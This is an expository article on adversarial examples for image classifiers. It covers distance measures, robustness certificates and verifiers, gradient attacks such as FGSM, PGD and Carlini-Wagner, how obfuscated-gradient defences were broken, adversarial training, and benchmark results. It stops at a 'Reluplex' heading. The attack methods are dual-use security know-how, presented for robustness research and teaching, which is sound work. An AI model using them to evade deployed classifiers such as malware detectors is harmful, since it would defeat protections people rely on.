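# Adversarial Examples for Image Classifiers: Finding, Ruling Out and Counting Them Around an Input

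## Adversarial examples and three questions about the images around an input

An image classifier is a program that gives every picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "ship". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with constants, called weights, set by training on labelled pictures. An adversarial example is an image that someone has changed so slightly that its true label stays the same, but the classifier now labels it wrongly. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the systematic study of this weakness to two groups that both published in 2013. Biggio and colleagues evaded trained classifiers by treating evasion as a minimization problem. Szegedy and colleagues independently found the same weakness in deep image networks and introduced the name "adversarial examples".

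The changes can be far too small to see. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, made the photograph classifier Inception v3 mislabel images by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a change of one brightness step out of 255.

### From pixels to a label

A computer represents an image as a list of numbers. A greyscale image of h × w pixels has hw numbers, and a colour image has 3hw because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255 (8 bits), and researchers divide by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1.

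The network passes this list through its layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants and applies a simple non-linear step, most often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer produces one score per class, and the label is the class with the highest score. Many networks then convert the scores into probabilities, but this keeps their order, so the label is the same.

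The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the highest score of any other class. If "cat" scores 7.1, "dog" 5.6 and "ship" 0.3, the label is "cat" and the margin is 1.5. A change to the picture alters the label when it pushes the margin below zero, whether by lowering the score for "cat" or raising the score for another class. A label's robustness therefore depends on how far the margin can fall as the pixels change. Maleki and Adibi (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, state this as the optimization problem of finding the greatest amount by which a wrong class can outscore the right one under any permitted change. If that amount is negative for every wrong class, no permitted change produces an adversarial example.

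### Three distances and a region

"Slightly" needs a number. Carlini and Wagner list the three distances in common use:

- ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value.
- ℓ2 distance is the Euclidean length of the change: square every difference, add the squares, take the root.
- ℓ0 distance is the number of pixels that differ. A pixel counts once even if all three of its colours move.

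A change that is small in one of the ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances can be large in another. Suppose we shift every value in a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels, which holds 3,072 values, by 8/255. The ℓ∞ distance is only 0.03, but the ℓ0 distance is 1,024 because every pixel changes. If we instead turn one black pixel white, the ℓ∞ distance is 1, the largest possible, and the ℓ0 distance is also 1, the smallest possible for any change. The two changes have almost the same ℓ2 length, 1.74 and 1.73, though the first looks like a faint haze and the second like a bright dot. Carlini and Wagner decline to say which of the three distances is best and concede that none measures human perception perfectly.

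A distance and a limit ε together define the perturbation region, usually all images within ε of the original. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, treats such a region as a reproducible statement of what the attacker may do, and warns against reading it as a theory of what looks alike to people. The region also includes only images whose pixel values lie between 0 (black) and 1 (full brightness). Image files store pixel values as whole numbers, and *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) argues for measuring distance between these stored images. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), all 120,000 attacked images were within 8/255 of their originals, but 7,042 had changes so small that rounding to 8 bits erased them.

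Instead of fixing ε one can ask how far away trouble begins. The robust radius is the distance from an input to its nearest adversarial example. Zhao writes it, for a classifier f at an image x, as

r(x) = inf { ‖δ‖ : f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) },

the greatest lower bound on the size of any change δ that alters the label.

### Find one, prove there is none, count them all

Given a classifier, an image it labels correctly and a region around that image, we can ask three questions. Does a search find an adversarial example in the region? Can we prove that the region contains none? If it contains any, how many are there?

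A search for an adversarial example is called an attack, and a proof that the region contains none is called a certificate. The robust radius is the distance from the input to the nearest adversarial example. An attack that finds one at distance d shows that the robust radius is at most d, and a certificate for radius c shows that it is at least c. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes certificates as conservative lower bounds on the radius. A failed attack gives no bound, because a better search might have succeeded.

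Attacks and certificates also give bounds for a whole test set. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and that have no adversarial example within ε. It is at least the certified accuracy, which is the share with a correct label and a certificate at ε, and at most the share that survives an attack. In an example that Maleki and Adibi give for handwritten digits, the upper bound on robust accuracy was 48%, and two verifiers working in sequence certified 36% of the images, which left 12% undecided.

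A verifier is a program that tries to produce certificates. It is sound if it never declares a region safe when the region contains an adversarial example, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every case with a proof or a counterexample. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. Incomplete verifiers are faster but leave some cases open. The share can be small, and *E-Globe* (2026) presents an incomplete method that settles nearly all its test cases. A complete verifier can also be used to narrow down the robust radius by repeated halving, as Brau and colleagues point out. Each step tests the midpoint of the interval where the radius must lie and keeps the half that must contain it, so ten steps shrink the interval about a thousandfold.

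Papers define "complete" in different ways. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, require only that a complete verifier return "true" whenever the region is safe. By that standard, an attack that returns "true" whenever its search fails is complete but unsound.

The yearly competition for these programs penalizes a wrong answer much more than a failure to answer. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) sets out the rules. Each task consists of a network, a property to check (for example, that the label of one image holds within ε) and a time limit. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. If two programs disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce the image.

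Baluta, Saxena and colleagues later asked, in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (2019), how many adversarial examples a network has. They reasoned that training is random, so the mere existence of a few bad inputs should surprise nobody. A verifier's counterexample shows that a region contains at least one violation, but not how many similar ones it contains, as *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) notes. Quantitative verification means computing or bounding the adversarial fraction, which is the number of adversarial examples divided by the number of images in the region. Where pixel values vary continuously, the fraction is a ratio of volumes. A count of zero certifies that the region has no adversarial examples, so counting is at least as hard as proving there are none. There is a separate dispute about whether a small fraction should reassure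 anyone facing an attacker, who needs only one image.

### Nine pixels, worked in full

Suppose each pixel in a three-by-three picture is either on or off. The six pixels in the two left columns are on, and the three in the right column are off. The classifier answers "yes" when at least five pixels are on and "no" otherwise. We assume that the true label is "yes" and stays "yes" after any two or three pixels are flipped.

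This tiny rule also appears in real networks. In a binarized network, whose weights and neuron outputs each take only two values, every neuron is a test of this kind. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) writes each neuron as a check on whether at least k of its inputs are true, after negating some of them where the weights require it. The rule here has nine inputs, and k is 5.

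Let the score of "yes" be the number of pixels that are on, and fix the score of "no" at 4.5. The original picture has six pixels on, so its margin is 6 − 4.5 = 1.5. Flipping one pixel changes the count by exactly one, so after any single flip the margin is at least 0.5 and the answer is still "yes". This argument is a certificate for ℓ0 radius 1, and it covers all nine one-flip pictures without the need to check any of them individually.

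At two flips the argument gives out, since the margin could drop to −0.5. There are 36 ways to choose two pixels from nine, and they fall into groups according to what the two pixels were before:

| The two flipped pixels were | Ways to choose them | Pixels on afterwards | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| both on | 15 | 4 | no |
| one on, one off | 18 | 6 | yes |
| both off | 3 | 8 | yes |

The region of radius 2 therefore contains 46 pictures: the original, nine with one flip and 36 with two. Fifteen of them are adversarial.

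An attack on this region reports one picture, say the one with the top two pixels of the left column switched off. That puts the robust radius at 2 or less. The certificate for radius 1 rules out any adversarial example within one flip, and flips come in whole numbers, so the robust radius is exactly 2. The attack does not show that fourteen more such pictures exist, and which of the fifteen it returns depends on how it searches. *Robustness Verification of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) reports the same effect on black-and-white digits of 5 × 5 and 7 × 7 pixels, where two solvers returned different sets of flipped pixels for the same image, and both sets fooled the network.

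A sound verifier can return "safe" for radius 1 but not for radius 2, where a complete verifier must return one of the fifteen pictures.

None of the 10 images within radius 1 are adversarial, compared with 15 of the 46 within radius 2 (about 33%) and 35 of the 130 within radius 3 (27%). The fraction falls from radius 2 to radius 3 even though the number of adversarial examples rises, because only 20 of the 84 ways to flip exactly three pixels change the answer. Those 20 switch off three lit pixels. The others switch on at least one pixel, which cancels part of the damage. So an adversarial fraction means little unless its radius is stated.

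### Why listing every image fails

Forty-six images are quick to check, and for a region this small the simplest method, running the classifier on every image, is sound and complete and also gives the exact count. It quickly becomes impractical for images of realistic size. A handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard test collection, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. If the digit is reduced to pure black and white, there are 307,721 images within two flips of it, which a computer can still list, and about 2.5 trillion within five.

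The number of images is far larger for colour images under an ℓ∞ limit. At ε = 8/255, a common choice, an 8-bit value can stay the same or move up to eight steps in either direction, which gives 17 possibilities. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 such values, which can change independently. If every value is at least eight steps from black and from full brightness, the region contains 17³⁰⁷² images, or about 10³⁷⁸⁰. Checking them at a billion images per second would take around 10³⁷⁶³ years. Even for an entirely black image, where each value can only rise and so has nine possibilities, the region contains 9³⁰⁷² images, or about 10²⁹³¹.

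*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018) made a similar estimate for photographs of 229 × 229 pixels at ε = 16/255. It allowed 32 values per pixel, which gives 32 to the power of 229², a number with about 79,000 digits. This is too low for a colour photograph, because each pixel has three colour channels, and each channel can take 33 values: the original and sixteen steps either way.

Faster computers will not close gaps this large. To prove or count anything about such a region, a method must either reach conclusions about enormous sets of images in single steps, as the one-flip argument did for nine pictures, or give only an estimate.

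### Stable is weaker than correct

A certificate shows that the label does not change within the region, but not that the label is right. Brau and colleagues observe that if a classifier is confidently wrong about a picture, a certificate guarantees only that it stays confidently wrong throughout the region. This limitation is often hard to see in research papers because they compute certified accuracy on test images whose true labels are known, whereas a deployed system has no true labels to check against.

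Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make this point with a classifier that gives every input the same label with a score of 0.75. Every image receives a certificate, but on a test set with ten equally common classes the classifier would be right one time in ten. They add that an image an attacker has already altered can also have a certificate. For example, if an attacker switches off three of the six lit pixels in the nine-pixel picture, three remain on and the classifier answers "no". Any single flip leaves two or four pixels on, so "no" has a certificate for radius 1. The original picture had a certificate for "yes" with the same radius, so the certificates can't be used to distinguish the attacked picture from the clean one.

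The region can also be too wide, so that it includes images whose true label has changed. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. They also tested an MNIST classifier with a certified accuracy of 87% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4, altering digits by hand within that radius until people read them differently. The classifier's labels matched the human labels on 12% of these images. The proofs were valid, but they certified that the label stayed the same on images where a good classifier should have changed it.

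The region may instead be too narrow. Cullen and colleagues say that the usual regions are unlikely to cover rotations and shifts. Moving the nine-pixel picture one column to the right flips six pixels, although anyone would still see the same shape. This classifier still outputs "yes" because it only counts pixels, but the radius-1 certificate gives no reason to expect that.

Whether a proof holds in practice also depends on the arithmetic. Proofs usually treat the network as a formula over exact real numbers, but deployed networks round at every step, and the result can depend on the precision and on the order of the additions. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. Szász and colleagues used such differences to build networks that behaved well in exact arithmetic but badly in a chosen computing environment, and with them they fooled every verifier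 they tested. Rounding can also put a counterexample in doubt when the margin is very close to zero. The 2026 competition reran each reported image in one fixed software environment. If the image violated the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, Ladner and colleagues gave the program its points but did not let the image overturn another program's proof.

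## 2013 to today: searching for attacks, and what a failed search shows

The two groups that found adversarial examples in 2013 set up the search differently, and attack programs still use both approaches. Biggio, Corona and colleagues limited how far an input could move and made the classifier as wrong as possible within that limit (*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, 2017, first appeared in 2013). Szegedy and colleagues picked a wrong label and looked for the smallest change that produced it.

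Biggio and colleagues studied classifiers that call an input "malicious" when a score g is positive and "legitimate" when it is negative. Starting from a malicious input x⁰, the attacker solves

minimize g(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max,

where d is a distance and d_max is the limit. They used gradient descent. The gradient of g is a list of slopes, one per input value, and each slope is the rate at which g rises as that value rises. The program takes a short step against the slopes, recomputes them at the new point, and moves the point back to the limit whenever a step overshoots.

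This search altered a handwritten "3" until a linear classifier labelled it "7", although the picture looked little like a 7. It was also used on a more practical target, software that detects malicious PDF files by counting keywords. An attacker can easily add keywords to a PDF but can hardly remove any, so the search was only allowed to raise the counts. Adding five to ten keywords almost always got a malicious file past a linear detector.

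Neural networks seemed much harder to evade. Biggio and colleagues attributed this to the search. Far from the boundary between the two labels, the slope of the network's score was close to zero, so the program stopped after a few steps. They then added a term that pulled the file towards known legitimate files. This gave the search a direction to follow across the flat region, and it evaded the networks much more often.

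Szegedy and colleagues worked with deep image classifiers. For an image x and a wrong label t, they wanted to

minimize ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = t, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1.

The condition f(x + r) = t is either true or false, so it has no slope to follow. They replaced it with a loss, a number that is large when the network gives t a low probability, and minimized c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, t) for different weights c, which was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, recall that this method reliably found adversarial examples, and that the same adversarial image often fooled several networks with different designs or training data.

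### One gradient step

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions, whereas early explanations had blamed their extreme non-linearity.

A classifier with four pixels shows the mechanism. Let its margin for the label "yes" be

2x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ − 2x₄ − 0.4,

and take the picture (0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5). The margin is 1.2 − 0.5 + 1.2 − 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.5, so the answer is "yes". Now let an attacker change each pixel by up to 0.1. The slopes are simply the weights 2, −1, 3 and −2. To lower the margin, the attacker darkens the pixels with positive weights and brightens those with negative weights, which gives (0.5, 0.6, 0.3, 0.6). The new margin is 1.0 − 0.6 + 0.9 − 1.2 − 0.4 = −0.3, and the answer changes.

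The margin fell by 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 3 + 2) = 0.8. No other change within 0.1 can lower it further, because every pixel has already moved the full distance in its worst direction. So if this step fails against a linear classifier, no adversarial example exists within that distance. At ε = 0.05, for example, the step lowers the margin by only 0.4, which leaves it at 0.1, so there is no adversarial example within 0.05. The robust radius in ℓ∞ distance is 0.5 / 8 = 0.0625. This reasoning requires the slopes to be the same everywhere. In a neural network they change from point to point, so a failed step doesn't rule out an adversarial example.

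With n input values and weights of average absolute value m, the margin can fall by εmn. This fall grows with the number of pixels, even though the ℓ∞ distance stays at ε. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 input values, so with an average absolute weight of 0.1 and ε = 8/255, the margin can fall by about 9.6.

Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into an attack, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

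Here L is the loss for the true label y and ∇ₓL is its gradient with respect to the pixels. The sign function keeps only the direction of each pixel's slope, so every pixel moves by exactly ε. One backward pass through the network computes all the slopes, so the attack takes very little compute.

If networks were strongly curved, a single straight step should rarely work. With ε = 0.25, such a step raised a linear classifier's error rate on handwritten 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%, and it made a deeper, non-linear network mislabel 89.4% of MNIST digits. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes, a step of 0.1 produced an error rate of 87.15%. These steps are much larger than the 8/255 (about 0.03) now usual for CIFAR-10.

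The linear account explains how tiny changes add up, but it doesn't describe every adversarial example. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues started searches from 100,000 random points around individual images. The searches ended at many separate peaks of the loss, in directions nearly at right angles to one another. Some of the successful changes pointed against the gradient at the original image.

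### Signals that people do not use

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that training produces weights an attacker can exploit in this way because the weights pick up real patterns in the data that are too faint or too strange for people to use.

They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to each image:

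E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0.

A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. Ordinary training rewards accuracy alone, so it has no reason to prefer robust features.

To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues gave each CIFAR-10 training image a random new label and altered the image slightly until a standard network agreed with that label. To a person, the altered images look wrongly labelled. A new network trained only on them classified 63.3% of ordinary, correctly labelled test images correctly, against 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. In a harder version of the test, all images of one class received the same wrong label, so a network that relied on their visible content would consistently misclassify ordinary images. The new network still got 43.7% right. The alterations are therefore unlikely to be meaningless quirks of the first network, since a second network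 learned from them to recognize real photographs.

In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues built training images that kept mainly the features that a robust network uses. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with considerable robustness. The idea that attacks exploit non-robust features also explains why attacks transfer between networks, because networks trained separately on similar data learn similar features of this kind.

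The feature account has two known gaps, and Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge both. Goh found that some robust information leaks into the randomly relabelled images and accounts for a small part of the accuracy. Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that don't transfer and from which a new network learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", blind spots specific to one set of weights. So the feature account explains many adversarial examples, but not all.

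More recently, Gorton and Lewis (2025) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that adversarial examples can be caused by superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting the features' directions overlap. Because of the overlap, small changes to many features can add up to a large false signal for another. In toy models, Gorton and Lewis found that changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and that training for robustness changed superposition. In ResNet-18, a standard image network, they report only the second effect, which is weaker evidence that superposition is the cause. They also write that the field has no consensus.

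A purely geometric argument also links adversarial examples to high dimension. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) summarizes results showing that if a high-dimensional cube or sphere is divided into a few sizeable parts, most points lie close to a part other than their own. For example, if all black-and-white images of 28 × 28 pixels are split into two equal classes by any rule, at least 99% of them are within 42 pixel flips of the other class. But nearly all of those images are random static, so the result may not apply to digits or photographs. The filtered training images of Ilyas and colleagues are also evidence against dimension as a full explanation, because they had as many pixels as the originals but produced a much more robust network.

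### Searches with many steps

When the slopes change from point to point, an attack can gain by taking small steps and recomputing. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y)) ),

where α is the step size and Π moves the image back into the perturbation region. Under an ℓ∞ limit, Π resets any value that has moved more than ε to exactly ε from the original. It also keeps each value between black and full brightness. Mądry and colleagues began at a random point in the region, and for CIFAR-10 they used up to 20 steps of 2/255 within a limit of 8/255. Restarting from other random points gives the search more chances.

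PGD is Biggio's version of the problem, with a fixed limit and the greatest possible loss. The Carlini-Wagner attack of 2016 takes up Szegedy's version. For a target label t and class scores Z, it solves

minimize ‖δ‖₂² + c · max( max_{i≠t} Z_i(x + δ) − Z_t(x + δ), −κ ).

The first term keeps the change small. The second falls as t's score rises relative to the others, and stops falling once t leads by κ. The label doesn't change if c is too small, and the change is bigger than necessary if c is too large, so the program tries several values of c and keeps the smallest change that works. It keeps pixels in range by writing each one as ½(tanh w + 1) and searching over w, which can take any value.

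On the four-pixel classifier, the smallest ℓ2 change that brings the margin to zero is (−0.056, 0.028, −0.083, 0.056), with length 0.118. This change moves each pixel in proportion to its weight, while the gradient sign method moves every pixel by the same amount. The third pixel changes by 0.083, more than the ℓ∞ radius of 0.0625, so the smallest change under ℓ2 is not the smallest under ℓ∞.

For a deep network neither attack is sure to find the best change.

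### Defences that only stopped the search

In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) reported a defence that cut an attack's success rate from 95% to under 0.5%. In defensive distillation, a first network labels the training images with softened probabilities, and a second network learns from those labels. Papernot and colleagues found that this shrank the gradients used by attacks by a factor of 10³⁰, which they took as an explanation for the attack's lower success rate.

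The evidence was weak because the gradients were so small. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, point out that distillation makes the scores larger before the network converts them into probabilities. If the scores of two classes differ by a margin of 1.5, the loss has a slope of about 0.18 with respect to that margin. Multiplying both scores by 100 raises the margin to 150 and reduces the slope to about 10⁻⁶⁵. Single-precision arithmetic rounds that to zero, so a gradient attack can't tell how to change the input. But multiplying all scores by 100 doesn't change any labels, so every adversarial example is still there.

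Carlini and Wagner scaled the scores back down during the attack and made two other minor changes. The attack then produced the label they wanted on 96.4% of images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. Their optimization attack from the same year avoids the problem by using score differences directly, and it succeeded on distilled networks every time.

Two years later, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The designers of all nine claimed, without proof, that their defences withstood an attacker with full access to the network. Seven of the defences relied on hiding useful gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partially, within the limits that the designers had set for the attacker.

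They describe three ways in which a defence can hide gradients, and an answer to each:

- Some defences include a step with no usable slope, such as one that cleans up the image before classification. The attack runs this step as usual, but when it computes the gradient it substitutes a smooth function that behaves similarly. If cleaning hardly changes the image, the substitute can be "leave the image as it is".
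- Some defences alter the input or the network at random, so a single gradient is unreliable. The attack averages gradients over many random draws.
- Some defences run a long loop before classifying, and gradients through the loop vanish or explode. The attack searches only among images that the loop would leave unchanged.

Of the seven defences that hid gradients, four dropped to 0% accuracy and two others fell to 5% and 9%. The seventh, which was only partially broken, kept 55% on MNIST. It used a generative model to clean images. Athalye and colleagues showed that the principle behind this defence gave 0% accuracy in theory, but imperfections in the actual model made their attack less effective. The two defences that did not hide gradients trained the network on attacked images. One of them, by Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, and the other kept 15% at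 about half that ε.

Athalye and colleagues also list signs that a search has got stuck:

- A one-step attack beats an attack with many steps.
- An attack without access to the network's gradients beats one with access.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient search finds none.
- A larger ε does not raise the success rate.
- With no limit on the change at all, the attack still fails on some images.

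In each case, the attack does worse than we know is possible. For example, an attacker who can change an image without limit could replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog. These checks can expose a weak search, but passing them does not prove that a search is strong. Athalye and colleagues caution that the checks may miss some cases.

### Training against the attack

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training process. Mądry and colleagues write it as

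min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where θ stands for the network's weights, S for the permitted changes, and E for the average over training images. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the designer's. In practice, the program attacks each batch of images with PGD and then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked versions. With seven attack steps, as in their CIFAR-10 training, each update needs about eight gradient computations where ordinary training needs one.

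If we could compute the inner maximum exactly, a low enough loss would guarantee that no permitted change fools the network on those images. But the loss has many local maxima inside the region, and each run of PGD climbs toward only one of them, so the loss it finds is at most the true maximum. Adversarial training therefore minimizes a lower bound on the worst-case loss, as Brau and colleagues point out, and reducing that bound does not necessarily reduce the worst-case loss. Training for provable robustness minimizes an upper bound instead.

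Training against a weak inner attack can produce a network that resists only that attack. Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained on one-step examples, which cut the error on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, but they tested the defence with the same attack they had used in training. Mądry and colleagues found that, for large ε, networks trained this way learned to handle the narrow set of images that the one-step attack produces and had no robustness against PGD.

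They had better evidence for PGD itself. Although the 100,000 restarts reached many different peaks, the peaks had very similar heights, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, and that a network robust to PGD would therefore be robust to all such attacks. They also found that training against PGD requires a large enough network, because small ones learned to assign every image to the same class.

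Their CIFAR-10 network labelled 87.3% of unchanged test images correctly. It got 56.1% right under a one-step attack, 50.0% under seven PGD steps, and 45.8% under twenty. The MNIST network got 93.2% right under 40 steps and 89.3% under 100 steps with 20 restarts. Each network's weights stayed the same throughout, so the differences come entirely from the effort put into the search.

### A standard test and where accuracy stands

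When research groups tune their own attacks on their own defences, a weak attack makes the defence look stronger than it is. AutoAttack, released in 2020, removes most of that freedom by running four attacks with no settings to tune: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, a search for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and a random search. An image counts as surviving only if all four fail. The random search uses only the classifier's scores, so it still works when gradients are useless.

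RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It restricts entries to classifiers that have usable gradients, always give the same answer for the same input and run no optimization loop, which excludes the three kinds of defence that Athalye and colleagues broke. The effectiveness of a standard attack depends on how well it suits the defence, so this restriction helps make the scores comparable.

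The choice of attack still changes conclusions. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested several small add-on modules, including its own, A3. All the networks below are adversarially trained ResNet-18s tested on CIFAR-10, and the figures are percentages of images labelled correctly.

| Network | Unchanged images | One step | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
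|---|---|---|---|---|
| No add-on | 85.04 | 56.96 | 49.12 | 44.28 |
| With CAS | 82.45 | 56.81 | 50.02 | 43.40 |
| With CIFS | 80.62 | 57.34 | 51.30 | 43.65 |
| With A3 | 84.37 | 62.43 | 58.66 | 47.28 |

Under 20-step PGD, all three add-ons improve on the plain network. Under AutoAttack, CAS and CIFS do slightly worse than the plain network, and A3's lead over it shrinks from 9.5 points to 3. The plain network's accuracy is about five points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, so the conjecture of Mądry and colleagues holds fairly well for standard adversarial training but is less reliable for modified networks.

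*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, with CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ entries dating from 2018 to 2024. The most robust CIFAR-10 model labels 93.6% of unchanged images correctly, and 75.28% under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. This is a large advance on the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reported under a weaker test. But AutoAttack still turned a correct answer into a wrong one for about 18% of the test images, and 75.28% is only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

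Bunzel is mainly interested in how much accuracy models lose on ordinary images in exchange for robustness. The table gives averages for each group of models in percent and the accuracy lost in percentage points. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Test | Models | Unchanged images | AutoAttack | Lost against a matched ordinary network | Lost against the best ordinary network |
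|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5 | 53.4 | 7.6 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8 | 76.4 | 3.5 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6 | 32.1 | 17.5 | 29.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1 | 46.7 | 8.5 | 17.9 |

The matched comparison is the fairer measure of how much accuracy is lost through adversarial training, because the best ordinary networks often have a different design and more training data. It is only approximate, because for 94 of the 184 models with a match, Bunzel had no accuracy figure for the exact design and used one for a similar design. With exact matches only, the average loss ranges from 4 to 14 points across the four tests. The most robust CIFAR-10 model is 5.9 points less accurate than the best ordinary network, which is a smaller loss than average.

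Much of the progress on CIFAR-10 has come from larger networks and more training images. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which these gains level off near 90% accuracy under attack. Part of the remaining gap comes from altered images that also fool people, so 100% accuracy at that ε would be the wrong target.

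## From 2016: exact proofs that a region contains no adversarial example

To prove that a region is safe, a program must account for every point in it, including those an attack would never visit. In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2016), Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues attempted this for full-sized image classifiers by replacing the region with a finite grid and checking the label at every grid point.

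### Covering a continuous region with a grid

Huang and colleagues' program starts at the original image and applies small fixed changes, which they call manipulations. A manipulation might raise one value by a set step and lower another. The program applies them one after another, in every possible order, until it leaves the region, and checks whether the label changes along the way.

The label could still change and change back between two neighbouring grid points. Huang and colleagues prove that a finite search rules this out if the boxes between neighbouring grid points together cover the region and every manipulation is minimal. A manipulation is minimal if no point reachable by finer steps along the way has a label different from those at both ends. Anyone can arrange the boxes to cover the region, but whether a manipulation is minimal depends on the classifier, and Huang and colleagues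 concede that computing minimal manipulations is impractical. A grid with steps of one brightness level would include every stored image, but it would be far too large to search.

One of their examples shows how a coarse grid can miss a change of label. A network with two inputs labels points as lying above or below a curve. They searched a square around the point (3.59, 1.11), reaching 1 in each direction, with a grid of nine points. All nine had the same label, although part of the square has the other one. They then moved the search into the network's first hidden layer and varied two of its 20 neurons to get a new grid. When the program translated the new grid points back into inputs, one had the other label. The method works layer by layer because the steps in each layer should be finer than those in the layer before.

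In large networks the program could cover only part of a layer. For an MNIST classifier it changed at most 150 of the 21,632 values in the first hidden layer. For VGG16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million weights, it changed up to 20,000 of the 3.2 million values in the second layer. One street sign became a "bird house" after 6,346 changes, and for another sign the program found no adversarial example. To keep the work manageable, Huang and colleagues also treated groups of values as independent and accepted approximate refinement between layers. A "safe" result for these networks therefore covers the selected values and step sizes, not the whole region. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes later work that guarantees minimality with a Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the scores can change between grid points.

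### Checking on/off cases instead of points

The ReLU allows a different kind of exhaustive check. A ReLU neuron is "on" when the weighted sum of its inputs is positive and passes through unchanged, and "off" when its output is zero. In either state the neuron is a linear function. So once we fix every neuron as on or off, the whole network is linear, and the inputs that produce that combination form a region with flat sides. Finding the lowest value of a linear function in such a region is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly.

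Take a network with two inputs and two neurons, whose margin is

3.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

and let both inputs range over [−1, 1]. The two diagonals of this square mark where the neurons switch, and they cut it into four triangles.

| First neuron | Second neuron | Triangle | Margin | Lowest margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | right | 3.5 − 2x₁ | 1.5 |
| on | off | top | 3.5 − x₁ − x₂ | 1.5 |
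| off | on | bottom | 3.5 − x₁ + x₂ | 1.5 |
| off | off | left | 3.5 | 3.5 |

A linear function on a triangle takes its lowest value at a corner. The top triangle, for example, has corners (0, 0), (1, 1) and (−1, 1), where the margin is 3.5, 1.5 and 3.5. The lowest margin in the square is 1.5, so the region contains no adversarial example.

We evaluated the margin at only five points, the centre and the four corners of the square, but the method proves that no point in the square is an adversarial example. A grid search over the same five points would have found the same margins but proved nothing about the points between them. The method can also show that the square does contain an adversarial example. If the constant were 1.8 instead of 3.5, the lowest margin would be −0.2, and the corner (1, 1) would be an adversarial example.

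### Reluplex

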